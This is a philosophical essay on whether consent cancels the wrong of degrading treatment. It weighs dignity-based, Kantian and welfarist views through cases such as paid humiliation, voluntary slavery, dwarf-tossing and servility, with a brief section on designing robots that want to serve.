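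If this is right, one can refuse to recognise voluntary slavery without appealing to dignity. Dan-Cohen doubts it, because every contract restricts people's future choices and we don't usually ask whether each one leaves the parties freer overall. But an employee who breaks her contract can usually leave and pay damages, whereas a slave has given up the power to leave any arrangement. It seems reasonable to treat such an extreme case differently. Mill's argument is weaker when a kind master leaves her slave free to do almost everything he wants. It also explains only why others should not hold the slave to his bargain, while a believer in dignity also wants to say that the master should never have offered it.

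Mill's reasons also count in Ruth's favour. She gave up hardly any liberty, and since she could have left at any point, her staying is good evidence that the bargain suited her.

### Can we imagine slavery without the harm?

Perhaps we shouldn't trust our reactions to these imaginary slaves. Real slaves suffered terribly and had almost no control over their lives, and a critic could say that when we remove these facts, we remove what made slavery wrong. Dan-Cohen rejects this objection. He thinks slavery is unjust by its nature, so when we call someone a slave, we already describe him as a victim of injustice and needn't investigate how his life is going.

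This argument seems too quick. If being a slave entails being a victim of injustice, the critic can ask whether the contented man with all those options is a slave in that sense. If being a slave only means being someone's legal property, we still need to ask whether that is unjust when he loses nothing by it.

Dan-Cohen's view that harmless acts take their meaning from the usual harmful ones gives the critic a further argument. If we strongly associate slavery with cruelty, that association might explain why we condemn the harmless case, whether or not it is wrong. Dan-Cohen thinks the typical case changes what the unusual one means, while the critic thinks it distorts how we judge the unusual one. We should expect to feel discomfort on either view, so we can't use the example of the happy slave to decide between them.

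### Castration or thirty years in prison

The castration case, which Dan-Cohen calls *State v. Braxton*, involved real people. In 1983 three men aged 19, 21 and 27 pleaded guilty in South Carolina to a rape so violent that the woman needed four pints of blood and five days in hospital, as Time's *Law* reported. The judge gave them the maximum sentence of thirty years but offered to suspend it, with five years' probation, if they agreed to surgical castration. All three appealed, then changed their minds and went to court to get the operation.

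*State v. Brown* (1985) is a South Carolina Supreme Court case, unrelated to the New Jersey case about the husband. Without mentioning dignity, the court held that the condition was void because castration is a form of mutilation, which the state constitution forbids as cruel and unusual punishment. It noted that it had earlier struck down banishment as a condition of probation, even where the defendant agreed.

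Dan-Cohen argues that neither autonomy nor welfare can explain the decision. The men wanted the operation, so refusing it restricted their choices, and nobody suggested that they were wrong to think it better for them than thirty years in jail. He adds that most of us would dislike optional flogging about as much as compulsory flogging. This seems true, and it is a strong point, because many prisoners might prefer a flogging to several years in a cell, and concern for them can hardly be our reason for not offering one.

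But Dan-Cohen leaves out several facts that are relevant to a welfarist. The men were choosing between two punishments set by the same judge, and one of their lawyers told Time that at first they "really didn't understand the import". If judges could make such offers, they might impose longer sentences to get defendants to accept. The court's decision also didn't necessarily leave the men with thirty-year sentences. The majority sent them back for new sentences, while two judges, in a concurring opinion, would have let the original ones stand. Other people's interests were also at stake, since the operation would have led to the release of three violent men. Any of these might be a reason to withdraw the option, and none of them applies to Ruth.

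### Does dignity come first?

Dan-Cohen also claims that dignity takes priority over welfare and autonomy when they conflict. If he is right, Ruth's six months of leave could not justify the man's contempt, however much she enjoyed them. He defends the claim in two ways.

Dan-Cohen first argues that welfare and autonomy only appear to be basic moral values. A basic value should always count in favour of whatever contains it, other things being equal. But few people would see any moral merit in secretly sending a mass murderer on a Caribbean holiday, even if it did no harm. And a deliberate killing is worse than an accidental one because it expresses more of the killer's autonomy. A utilitarian would reply that the holiday is good if it has no bad effects, and that we resist this only because we want murderers to suffer. Even if Dan-Cohen is right about both cases, they show only that welfare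 and autonomy can count for nothing in a murderer's case, and nobody doubts that Ruth's welfare counts.

Dan-Cohen's other argument begins with self-interest. We each care about our own welfare and freedom, and if these are secure we may not mind whether others respect us. But other people's welfare and freedom don't matter to us in the same way. To take each other's interests seriously, we have to recognise that we are equally important. He concludes that this equal worth, or dignity, is more fundamental than the interests it gives us reason to care about.

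One can accept this and still think that the man did nothing wrong. If Ruth's worth is the reason we should care about her welfare and her choices, it would be strange if respecting it required us to set both aside. Dan-Cohen says that dignity must involve more than the importance people attach to their own interests, but even if it does, it needn't outweigh those interests whenever they conflict. Taken literally, his priority claim would also forbid us to insult a stubborn man even if that were the only way to get him out of a burning house, and it would be absurd to let him burn.

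### Sacking a woman who agrees to it

Bengtson and Munch, in *Consensual Discrimination*, have a more ordinary example of a wrong that seems to survive consent. Boss fires Employee because she is a woman, and would have kept her if she had been a man. This is a standard case of wrongful discrimination. In a second version, Employee validly consents to being fired because of her sex, and Boss would not have fired her otherwise. Bengtson and Munch think that there is still something wrong with what Boss does, even if he no longer wrongs Employee. They point out that few legal systems let people waive their claims against discrimination. They then argue that the leading theories of discrimination can't explain what is wrong in the second version:

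- Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks discrimination is bad because it harms people. But consent usually makes it permissible to harm someone, except perhaps in extreme cases such as killing, and losing a job is not that extreme. He gives extra weight to harms that fall on people who are badly off or don't deserve them, but Bengtson and Munch doubt that we should care about such patterns when the people concerned have chosen to upset them.
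- Benjamin Eidelson thinks discrimination is disrespectful, either because it gives someone's interests less weight for no good reason or because it ignores her autonomy. But Employee might ask Boss to give her interests less weight, as a shipwrecked man might tell his rescuers to save somebody else. And Boss hardly ignores her autonomy if he acts only with her consent.
- Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination is wrong because it makes people unequal, for instance by keeping a group subordinate or by denying its members basic goods. But we can suppose that the firing takes place in an otherwise equal society, and one firing would not make women subordinate.
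- Julian Jonker thinks that discrimination typically wrongs people through someone else, as when an employer fires a white man for marrying a black woman. But if both husband and wife agreed to the firing, Bengtson and Munch think it would look just as bad.

Their own explanation is that Boss is irrational because he treats Employee's sex as a reason to fire her when it isn't one. Consent normally removes a reason against doing something. If you let me borrow your car, your ownership is no longer a reason for me not to drive it. But consent can't make an irrelevant fact relevant, so Boss is acting on a bad reason even if Employee consents. Her sex isn't a reason to keep her on either. If she and Boss had agreed to part ways without either considering her sex, nobody would object.

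This explains why consent doesn't help, but it implies that Boss's fault is rather slight. Suppose he fires another employee, also with her consent, because she was born on a Tuesday. That is at least as irrational as firing someone for being a woman, yet it seems silly rather than sexist. Bengtson and Munch can say that sexism is normally much worse than silliness because it brings harm and disrespect, most of which consent has removed here. But if the sexist firing still seems worse, irrationality can't be the whole explanation.

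A believer in dignity can easily explain the difference, because people who fire women for being women usually think less of them, while nobody thinks less of people born on a Tuesday. Bengtson and Munch don't consider a theory like Dan-Cohen's, on which the firing could be insulting because of what such firings usually express. But they don't say whether Boss looks down on women or has some private quirk, and readers may be assuming that Boss looks down on women. Readers may also be thinking of other women. If employers could escape the law by getting their staff to agree, they would pressure them to agree, which is probably one reason so few legal systems allow such agreements.

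The irrationality account does let us criticize the rich man. He treated Ruth as a dog partly because he thought she belonged on the floor, and her signature on a contract couldn't have made that a good reason. But this is a criticism of his thinking more than a complaint on her behalf, since it would apply equally if he had picked her for her star sign.

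## Can people wrong themselves by accepting degradation?

On Kant's view, Ruth can't waive her claim to the man's respect because she also owes respect to herself. People often talk this way, as when we tell a friend in a bad job that she owes it to herself to leave. But it is odd for one person to be both debtor and creditor. And even if Ruth wronged herself, we would still have to explain why that gives her a complaint against the man.

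### Kant on grovelling

Kant thought we have many duties to ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* lists duties to develop our talents and to avoid suicide, overeating, avarice and servility, among others. According to the Encyclopedia's *Obligations to Oneself*, he once said in a lecture that these duties "have nothing to do with well-being", so on his view Ruth could not defend herself by pointing to her six months of leave.

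For Kant, a servile person behaves as if she were not everyone's equal. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he tells his readers not to become "the vassals of men", not to flatter or beg, and not to accept favours they could do without. He thinks grovelling on the ground is beneath human dignity even before heavenly things, so he would hardly approve of grovelling before another person.

Some of Kant's other examples are hard to take seriously. He thinks it unworthy to cry out in pain, and he calls selling one's hair "not entirely free from blame". One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that selling one's labour also means using one's body for money, so it's unclear why that isn't just as bad. But Kant objects to servility because it means acting as though one were worth less than others, as Ruth did for a whole evening, and that objection doesn't depend on his views about the body.

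She did it without believing she was inferior, which makes her the kind of person Kant had in mind. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, points out that Kant didn't think anyone could sincerely conclude that they had less moral worth than others, because we all necessarily see ourselves as ends. On his account, people who belittle themselves are either doing it on purpose, perhaps to win someone's favour, or deceiving themselves. Stark finds this implausible, and she is surely right that some people sincerely believe they are inferior.

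Kant's most famous remark on servility is less useful to the man's critics: "Whoever makes himself a worm cannot complain when he is then trampled underfoot." This seems to mean that if Ruth made herself a worm, she did wrong and can't blame the man for what followed. Bauer (2022), in *‘Do Not Make Yourself a Worm’*, suggests a milder description, on which people sometimes only expose their dignity to violation by others. Someone who leaves his front door open exposes his house to burglary but can still complain about the burglar. Ruth, however, did more than expose herself to degrading treatment, because she invited it and took part in it.

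### Hill's three servile people

The modern debate began with Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect*, which first appeared in 1973. Hill wanted to know what could be wrong with servility when servile people sacrifice only their own interests. He described three of them:

- The Uncle Tom is a Black man who defers to white people and sees nothing amiss when they treat him unfairly. He thinks that Black people don't have the same rights as white people.
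- The Self-Deprecator is so ashamed of his failings that he puts up with mistreatment, even when it has nothing to do with them. He thinks that he has to earn his rights.
- The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She is happy and proud to do so, because she thinks that a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

All three misunderstand their rights. Hill thought that people could also be servile if they understood their rights perfectly well but cared too little about them, and gave way whenever somebody else had a whim. Hay, in *The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, summarises his objection, which we can set out in steps:

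1. Morality gives every person the same basic rights.
2. Anyone with a proper regard for morality must therefore take each person's equal standing seriously, including their own.
3. Servile people publicly and systematically disavow their own standing.
4. They therefore lack a proper regard for morality, even if they make nobody miserable.

This argument is clever because it doesn't require the servile person to be worse off, and it explains why we might object to the Deferential Wife's attitude without doubting that she is happy. But it doesn't easily apply to Ruth. She knows her rights, spent a week deciding whether to exercise them, and disavowed her standing for one evening in private. Hill says of the wife that "she does not subordinate herself as a means to happiness", and that she isn't trading her deference for his. Ruth was making that kind of trade. One could say that she valued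 her rights too little, but £20,000 gave her a substantial reason to accept.

Another of Hill's suggestions does apply to Ruth. He thought that each of us may have a right to some minimum of respect that we can't give up. Even if someone is willing to let others humiliate him, they should still acknowledge that he is their equal, and if he agrees to the humiliation, he acts as if he had waived a right that he still has. This is somewhat plausible, because we need some moral standing to waive any right, and it would be strange if we could give up that standing itself. But Ruth can keep her standing and still let the man deny it to her face, just as a scholar can let a crank call her a fraud without giving up her professorship.

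### Revisions and replies

Marilyn Friedman's 1985 reply, *Moral Integrity and the Deferential Wife*, shifted the focus from the wife's rights to her integrity. A woman who lets her husband decide what is worth caring about may also let him decide what is right, and she could end up helping him do something terrible. This danger is real, but the account seems incomplete, because a wife might refuse to help her husband cheat his business partners and still count her own friendships as insignificant beside his career. Baron (1985), in *Servility, critical deference and the deferential wife*, argued that the wife violates a duty to herself not to be servile. This goes further than Hill, who called servility a defect but thought it absurd to say that people could literally violate their own rights.

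In *Self-respect reconsidered* (1982), Hill accepted that his account didn't cover every failure of self-respect. People can understand and value their equal rights and still fall short of standards they have set for themselves, like a gifted painter who turns out bad work for money and despises himself for it. This would explain why some people should refuse the rich man's offer. If Ruth had always sworn that she would never crawl to anybody, she might have betrayed herself by accepting. But she had no such standard, and the revised account makes the wrong depend on what she expects of herself. A critic who thinks that nobody should accept the offer needs a reason that applies whatever standards people set for themselves.

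### Could she let herself off?

The classic objection to duties to oneself is that you could cancel them whenever you liked. If I owe you five pounds, you can tell me to forget it. If I owe myself five pounds, I can tell myself to forget it, and it is hard to see how I was ever bound to pay. Kant noticed the problem himself. Marcus Singer gave the modern version in 1959, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as three premises:

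1. If you have a duty to someone, they have a right against you.
2. If they have a right against you, they can give it up and release you.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If all three are true, nobody has duties to themselves. Singer thought that when we say someone owes it to herself to leave a job, we only mean that she is entitled to leave and would be foolish to stay.

Most people who disagree with Singer reject one of the first two premises. Kantians often say that duties to oneself aren't like debts. We should love our neighbours because they matter, and they can't release us by deciding not to matter. Similarly, Ruth should value herself because she matters, and she can't change that by agreeing to crawl. This seems a good reply to Singer, but it makes her duty partly a matter of attitude, and her attitude was fine, since she never thought that she belonged on the floor.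 To show that she breached the duty, we would have to argue that crawling for money is incompatible with valuing oneself, whatever one is thinking at the time.

Paul Schofield proposes instead that we can make demands on ourselves from different points in our lives. On his view, a young smoker wrongs the older self who will get lung cancer, and she can't waive the older self's claim because she doesn't yet have that self's perspective. Critics reply that this is too strict, since we are surely allowed to take a medicine now that will have unpleasant side effects later. Schofield's proposal also doesn't imply that Ruth wronged herself, because her later self greatly enjoyed the six months off and would make the same bargain again.

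Other philosophers reject the third premise. G. A. Cohen compared a person to a lawmaker who can repeal her own laws but is bound by them until she does. Schofield objects that a duty you can escape by an act of will isn't much of a duty. Even if Cohen is right, his view doesn't help Ruth's critics, because she presumably repealed the duty when she accepted the offer.

### When people wrong themselves

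Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, in *Wronging Oneself*, think that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against other people. They begin with a man who took his own bike, pinched his own arm and poured hot coffee into his own mouth. He did nothing wrong, though he would have if he had done these things to a neighbour without asking. They think this is because he waived his rights against himself by deciding to do these things, much as he could have waived his rights against a friend by letting the friend pour the coffee.

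On this view, people rarely wrong themselves, because they normally agree to whatever they do, but they can when their decision isn't valid. If you carelessly forget that you are allergic to lavender and fill the room with it, you haven't validly agreed to the reaction, and you can blame yourself for it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue similarly that if the Deferential Wife has sex with her husband only because she thinks she isn't allowed to refuse, her consent doesn't waive her rights. Her husband wrongs her and she also wrongs herself, although she may have an excuse if others kept her ignorant.

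This explains why the wife's case troubles us more than Ruth's. Nobody kept Ruth ignorant of anything, and her decision was fully valid. So she wronged herself only if she has a right against degradation that she can't waive even by a valid decision.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt accept that there may be such rights. Suppose a healthy man volunteers his heart to a stranger with a mild arrhythmia. They think a surgeon who took it would be a murderer, and that both the surgeon and the donor would wrong the donor. They doubt that there could be things we may do to ourselves but can't authorise others to do for us, because they think authority doesn't weaken when we extend it to others.

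This is difficult to test on degradation, because Ruth can't easily do to herself what the man did to her. She could crawl around her own kitchen and eat from a bowl, but she would only be playing the fool, because there would be nobody for her to be lower than. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt allow that some wrongs are possible only between people. For example, you can't jump ahead of yourself in a queue. If degradation is one of these wrongs, we can't use what Ruth may do alone to work out whether she could authorise the man.

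### What has this to do with the man?

Even if Ruth breached a duty to herself, the man may not have wronged her, just as the host did not wrong his greedy guest. A critic still has to explain how her breach would make his treatment of her wrong.

Perhaps the man wronged Ruth as an accomplice, by helping her to wrong herself, just as a driver who takes a burglar to a house wrongs the householder. He did more than help, since the evening was his idea and he paid for it. But an accomplice is usually no guiltier than the person he assists, and it would be bizarre if Ruth owed herself a bigger apology than he owed her. The argument would also make too many people wrongdoers if we accept Kant's list, which includes accepting favours we could do without. Anyone who did us such a favour would be our accomplice in servility.

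A right that Ruth can't waive would connect the two more directly, because both she and the man would be violating it. He would then wrong her in the full sense, which is an advantage. But her duty to herself would add nothing to the case against him, because we would already know that he violated her right and would be inferring her failure from that. We would also still have to explain why she can't waive the right. The example of the heart suggests that a right becomes unwaivable when someone would lose a great deal for very little. If so, Ruth's right is clearly waivable, because she lost an evening and gained half a year.

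A critic could also say that the man had his own duty to respect her, whatever she owed herself. Zhao (2026), in *Self-Respect Is Incomplete Without Respect for Others*, holds that a servile person's waiver doesn't release anyone, because "an invitation to be mistreated does not give others a right to mistreat". *Wer sich aber zum Wurm macht*, an essay on Kant's remark about the worm, likewise says that we shouldn't step on people even when they behave like worms. Both claims sound right when the person is truly servile. We shouldn't take advantage of the Self-Deprecator just because he thinks he deserves it. But his confusion about his rights is a good reason to discount his invitation, and Ruth isn't confused about hers. Zhao's more general reason is that dignity is an inalienable right that nobody can waive, but that claim still needs an argument.

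If the man's duty doesn't rest on a right of Ruth's, it may not be a duty to her, and Zhao's account of arrogance suggests it could be a duty to himself. She argues that arrogant people lack self-respect, because they need others to look up to them before they can believe in their own worth. The rich man, who paid £20,000 to have someone crawl to him, fits this description very well, so perhaps he, rather than Ruth, failed in a duty to himself. That would be a serious criticism of him, but Ruth could only pity him for it, because he wouldn't have wronged her.

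I think the critic's best option is the unwaivable right, despite its drawbacks, because it is the only one that clearly gives Ruth a complaint. A critic who can establish that right doesn't need to show that Ruth wronged herself. Without it, any duties she may have to herself do little to weaken the man's defence.

### Learning to want less

The wife in Hill's example would not think she had given anything up. Her wishes have adapted to her role, and welfarists have their own account of what is wrong with that. A Kantian has to explain how she could wrong herself by doing what she sincerely wants.

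Hay gives a real and much grimmer example. In 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, 45.6 per cent of widowers in a survey rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although the widows as a group were in terrible condition. Hay explains that the widows had come to believe that scarce food shouldn't be wasted on them. She thinks their society terribly wronged them, but that they also wronged themselves by not resisting. She argues that we must protect our capacity to reason as well as respect it, and that oppression damages this capacity through hunger, poor education and low expectations.

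It seems harsh to blame a starving widow for wronging herself. If she was brought up to believe that her needs didn't count, she would have struggled to discover that they did. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (Superson 2010) rejects two arguments for excusing servile people because of their circumstances, but one can accept that servile people are sometimes responsible and still think that these widows mostly weren't. Hay also mentions that women who accept oppression may make it look acceptable to treat other women the same way. That is a plausible reason to resist, but it concerns what women owe to others, not to themselves. It also doesn't apply to Ruth, because nobody could have learned anything from her evening.

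Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, avoids blaming the wife. He thinks that her deference may come from her deepest values, and that she may have chosen it as freely as anyone chooses anything. But she has chosen a life in which she does what her husband wants simply because he wants it. Her choice can be fully autonomous while the life it leads to is less so. This seems to me the most accurate account of her loss, and it does not require her to be confused or oppressed. Ruth lost a little of the same autonomy whenever she came to the man's whistle, but she came because he was paying her, and by the next morning his wishes did not matter to her.

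### Beings made to enjoy serving

Philosophers have asked the same question about beings who would want to serve from the start. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen defends building robots that count as persons and love doing our laundry. He points out that such a robot would be doing what it most wanted. Its makers would have chosen its desires, but we didn't choose ours either, since they came from evolution and our parents. The robot would also have no earlier ambitions for its makers to suppress, whereas the wife may once have had some.

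Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious spacecraft whose designers made it want to fly into the Sun and die there for some scientific data. It goes gladly, but they think its designers did wrong by making a being of such value care so little about itself. If we ever make beings with the moral standing of humans, they say, we should design them to appreciate their own worth and leave them free to develop other values.

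Petersen's comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution is not an agent, and we would think badly of parents who raised a daughter to want nothing except to do their laundry. But Schwitzgebel and Garza mainly blame the designer. Once the robot exists and would be miserable without laundry to do, it is less clear what is wrong with letting it do the washing. They could also have little objection to a robot that knew it was our equal, had tried other things and still liked laundry best. Ruth also knew that she was the man's equal, but unlike this robot, she didn't like the work.

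## Can welfare explain what is wrong with degradation?

A welfarist who defends the rich man can still object to other degrading treatment. If guards make a prisoner bark, she will condemn them as firmly as any Kantian, and she can explain in several ways why they act wrongly. If one of these explanations also applies to Ruth's case, we can criticise the rich man without relying on a duty of respect that Ruth couldn't waive. But the explanations may apply only to real cases that resemble hers.

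### Dignity as part of a good life

The simplest explanation is that dignity is one of the things that make a life go well, so degrading someone harms her. John Stuart Mill, though a utilitarian, held a view of this kind. In *Utilitarianism*, he answered the complaint that a philosophy of pleasure is fit only for pigs by arguing that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that people who know both kinds can tell us which. He thought such people would not give up the pleasures of the mind "for any quantity" of bodily pleasure, and that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. He considered attributing this unwillingness to pride or the love of liberty, but decided that the best name for it was "a sense of dignity". In people who have it strongly, he thought, it is so large a part of happiness that they can't, except momentarily,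 want anything that conflicts with it.

Mill also held that things like music and health are both means to happiness and "a part of the end". He thought happiness was very different from contentment, so if dignity is part of happiness, people can lose happiness by losing dignity even if they feel perfectly content. A cheerful slave, for example, may be content without being happy.

Mill's remarks about becoming an animal don't count against Ruth's choice, because she kept all her higher faculties during her evening as a dog and then had six months' leave in which to use them. If she spent her leave reading and seeing friends, she gave up an evening's dignity for the pleasures that Mill ranked highest. His test also favours her choice, since she has experienced both the evening and the leave and would choose the same again. Mill thought that people who know the better pleasure but choose the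 worse do so out of weakness, taking whatever is nearest. That hardly describes Ruth, who thought about it for a week and accepted a dull evening for the sake of a distant benefit.

A critic of the man could still insist that Ruth lost some dignity because of the evening. But a benefit can usually make up for a loss, so the critic could condemn him for this one only by saying that no benefit could make up for it. Kriegel (2017), in *Dignity and the Phenomenology of Recognition-Respect*, compares Mill's idea with Kant's and describes dignity as a value whose smallest amount trumps any quantity of other values. That may be true of the worth of persons, but it is hard to believe about the parts of a good life. A woman who is going blind would be foolish to refuse an operation because the only surgeon who can perform it will sneer at her throughout. Even Mill accepted that people in extreme misery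 would exchange their lot for almost any other, however undesirable it seemed to them.

Defenders of dignity can object, as Gardner and Shute did about rape, that the harm to Ruth can't explain why the treatment is wrong if it harms her only because it is wrong. They may add that if the man had only damaged something valuable in her life, he could compensate her with money, as he could if he broke her vase. The welfarist will agree, and reply that the man did compensate her with money. Since Ruth gained more than she lost, the welfarist doesn't see what she has left to complain about.

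### Preferences that fit poor options

A second explanation is that people who accept degradation are often worse off than they think. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has come to want less because she couldn't get more. The idea is older than the term. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill attacked an English law that gave a husband whatever his wife earned or inherited and let him force her to return if she left. Defenders of the law pointed to the many wives who were devoted to their husbands. Mill answered that one could say just as much for slavery, since slaves in Greece and Rome quite commonly died under torture rather than betray their masters, even though many Romans treated their slaves cruelly. He thought people feel their strongest gratitude towards those who could crush them and choose not to. If he was right, a subordinate's devotion is poor evidence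 that her life is going well.

A person's choice among poor options can mislead us about her welfare in two ways. Sometimes she sees her situation clearly and picks the least bad option. Mill said that for people to whom society allows only servitude, "the free choice of servitude is the only, though a most insufficient, alleviation". A woman who picks the kindest master available has chosen sensibly, but her choice shows only that the other masters were worse. In other cases, poor options have changed what she wants. Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies if people have no chance to exercise it. Someone who has lost her sense of dignity in this way won't miss it, and she is no longer a good judge of what she has lost.

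If a woman has chosen the best of her bad options, taking it away only makes things worse. If her preferences have adapted to bad circumstances, ignoring them might do her some good, though we would need evidence that she would want something else in better circumstances. Wackenheim, who complained that he could find no other work, seems to have chosen the best of his bad options, and nobody showed that he had lost his sense of dignity.

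Ruth had a steady job and could have refused the offer and been no worse off, so neither description fits her. A critic might say that everyone in an unequal society, including Ruth, has learned to put up with contempt from the rich. That may be true, but the critic needs evidence of it besides her taking the money. A critic who treats taking the money as proof that her preferences are unsound is assuming that nobody with sound preferences would take it. We can also add to the story that Ruth grew up in a proud and egalitarian family and still thought that half a year off was worth a dull evening.

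A defender of dignity won't want to rely much on adaptive preferences anyway. If Hill's Deferential Wife would still want the same life after seeing all the alternatives, the welfarist would have to withdraw this objection to her marriage, but the defender of dignity would still think her husband should treat her as an equal, whatever she wants. The welfarist would be happy to withdraw it, because she thinks it would be arrogant to tell a woman of good judgement that she is wrong about her own life, and even stranger to say that she is right but that this doesn't matter.

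### Does dwarf-tossing harm other people?

Welfarists can also object to degradation because of what it does to people who never agreed to it. The most common example is the claim that dwarf-tossing lowers the standing of everyone with dwarfism. The argument goes like this:

1. Spectators see people treat a man with dwarfism as an object of fun.
2. Some of them, and some of the people who hear about it, then treat others with dwarfism in a similar way.
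3. Those others are worse off, although they consented to nothing and received no share of the fee.

Many people with dwarfism have said that they suffer from being ridiculed. *She finds people like you hilarious!*, an essay by a scholar with dwarfism, takes its title from what a woman in a shop told the scholar about her own young daughter. The essay also describes a German lawyer with dwarfism who successfully sued a witness for laughing and singing "Heigh Ho" at her in court. When Washington State considered banning dwarf-tossing in 2019, several people with dwarfism told a senate committee that the practice contributes to a culture of mockery and bullying (Associated Press 2019). One witness, Peter Reckendorf, had already survived an assault. He lived in constant fear that strangers would pick him up, according to The Vidette's *Senators seeks to outlaw dwarf tossing in Washington state*.

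It is harder to show that dwarf-tossing is responsible. "Heigh Ho" comes from Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, which has had a much larger audience than any nightclub act. The most direct evidence concerns Martin Henderson, an English actor with dwarfism. In October 2011 a stranger picked him up outside a pub and threw him to the ground, leaving him partially paralysed. Associated Press (2012) reported that he thought the attacker had got the idea from a dwarf-tossing event that some of England's rugby players had recently attended. But nobody had identified the attacker when Los Angeles Times' *Golden Globes* (2012) described the case, so Henderson could only guess at the motive. His guess is reasonable, since people rarely throw strangers and the event had been in the news.

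Some people with dwarfism reject this kind of argument, at least when it concerns gentler entertainment. The Hastings Center's *Lavish Dwarf Entertainment* profiles Danny Black, who works at parties as an elf or a leprechaun. His critics say he harms the image of everyone with dwarfism. Paul Steven Miller, a civil rights lawyer with dwarfism whom President Clinton appointed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, replied that Black is "not hurting or damaging anyone". The essay concludes from first-hand observation of Black in a crowded bar that he was improving people's attitudes, because after talking to him for a few minutes, they saw him as a nice man with a good sense of humour.

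This is a good defence of Black, but it doesn't transfer easily to dwarf-tossing. Black decides what the joke is and can turn it on a rude customer, whereas a man being tossed in a padded suit has little chance to charm anyone. (Black thinks he should be free to let people toss him, but says he wouldn't be stupid enough to do it.) Michelle Kraus of Little People of America made a similar distinction at the hearing, according to HeraldNet's *State ban on risky dwarf events draws support concern*. She said that wrestling by people with dwarfism takes skill and, unlike dwarf-tossing, has a counterpart among people of average height.

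Harm to others is probably the best welfarist objection to dwarf-tossing, and the harm to each person needn't be large. If a year of shows gives the performer 30 points of welfare but makes 1,000 other people a tenth of a point worse off, the others lose 100 points in total, more than the performer gains. We don't know the real figures, but it would be worth trying to find them. *‘Nobody Tosses a Dwarf!’* (2009), an article in *Bioethics*, recommends studying the effects of the practice, and the alternatives to it, before weighing them morally.

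Critics sometimes seem to mean that the shows harm people with dwarfism as a group, beyond any harm to individuals. Pruss (2013) is open to the idea that a group can be harmed as such, if it isn't an arbitrary collection of people. But this doesn't help a welfarist much, because she thinks a fall in a group's standing matters only if it makes somebody's life worse.

Defenders of dignity reply that an objection about bystanders ignores Wackenheim himself. If a few customers had thrown him in private and forgotten about it by morning, nobody else would have suffered, yet they would have treated him in exactly the same way. This case doesn't trouble the welfarist. Wackenheim wanted to be thrown, and she thinks the only people with a grievance are those whose own comfort suffered because of his job.

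Nobody watched Ruth's evening, so only the rich man could have carried its effects to other people. Mill thought that almost everyone will keep encroaching on people who yield until somebody resists. Letwin (2022) argues similarly in *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* that torturers can't keep their work separate from the rest of their character, and so become more likely to treat other people inhumanly. The rich man may be ruder to his housekeeper after an evening of whistling for Ruth. We have stipulated that he affected nobody else, but he couldn't have known that beforehand, so a welfarist can still accuse him of risking other people's welfare.

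This is the first welfarist criticism that the details of the test case don't rule out. But it is a criticism on the housekeeper's behalf, and it doesn't imply that the man wronged Ruth. Similarly, surgeons may become a little callous from cutting people open, but that doesn't give their patients grounds to complain about the surgery.

### A rule with good results

A welfarist may instead say that the man broke a good rule. Letwin uses this idea to defend the European Convention's absolute ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, which many people think utilitarians can't justify. His argument runs as follows:

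1. Welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences. People want others not to see them as debased, so degrading treatment can lower their welfare even if they are unaware of it.
2. An act is right if it satisfies informed preferences as fully as possible, but people would do badly if they tried to calculate this every day. They should follow the principles that would have the best results if most people accepted them. Letwin takes this two-level scheme from R. M. Hare.
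3. The best moral principle against degrading treatment has exceptions. A very poor state may be unable to afford decent prisons for dangerous criminals. Police may have to confine a crowd for a whole day without toilets because some of its members are likely to kill and no reinforcements can arrive in time.
4. The law in Europe should have no such exceptions, because the states that signed the Convention have enough money and police to avoid these choices.

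Letwin gives utilitarians a plausible reason to support an absolute legal ban on degrading treatment by officials. But the rich man isn't an official, and the moral principle is weaker than the legal one. The moral principle would probably also have an exception for consent, since Letwin says that for a utilitarian the main problem with torture is that the victim is made to feel a loss of standing "against their wishes", and Ruth had no wish to avoid the evening at that price.

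One could argue for a stricter rule. Suppose that rich people make 100 offers like the one Ruth received. Eighty go to people who are desperate or who misjudge how they will feel, and each of them ends up 10 points worse off by accepting. The other twenty go to people like Ruth, who each gain 20 points. If everyone accepts, the total loss is 800 and the total gain is 400, leaving out the buyers' enjoyment, so a flat ban would be better than no rule. An exception for people like Ruth would be better still if buyers applied it perfectly, because it would keep the gain of 400 without the losses. But each mistake would lose 10 points, so the flat ban would be better if buyers misapplied the exception to more than 40 of the 80. This could easily happen, since buyers have every reason to persuade themselves that the seller will be fine. Mill made the same kind of point about marriage when he said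 that laws must suit bad men as well as good ones.

Even if the flat ban is best, the man didn't necessarily act wrongly by breaking it. On Letwin's theory, the best principles only guide decisions, and an act is still right or wrong because of its results. The man's act had good results, so it was right, although he may have been wrong to trust his own judgement. Rule consequentialists say that an act is wrong whenever the best rules forbid it. They can condemn the evening outright, but they have to explain why we should care about a rule when following it helps nobody.

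Defenders of dignity object that this account still makes the wrong derivative. On this account, the man's treatment of Ruth was wrong only because similar treatment would hurt eighty other people. Similarly, perhaps a driver shouldn't run a red light on an empty road, because drivers who make exceptions for themselves cause accidents, but he hasn't wronged anyone. Dan-Cohen made much the same complaint about attempts to condemn Minkowski for the example he set to other doctors.

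Letwin also discusses an example from Mavronicola (2021), *Torture, Inhumanity and Degradation under Article 3 of the ECHR*, which builds a rival account on the idea of absolute wrongs. A torturer beats the soles of a man's feet without knowing that the man can't feel pain. Mavronicola counts this as a violation of the right against torture because of what the torturer is trying to do. Letwin thinks that a utilitarian would probably not, since the right exists to prevent intense pain or distress. Most people will side with Mavronicola about this case. But the man never consented to the beating, so one can agree with her and still think that Ruth has no complaint.

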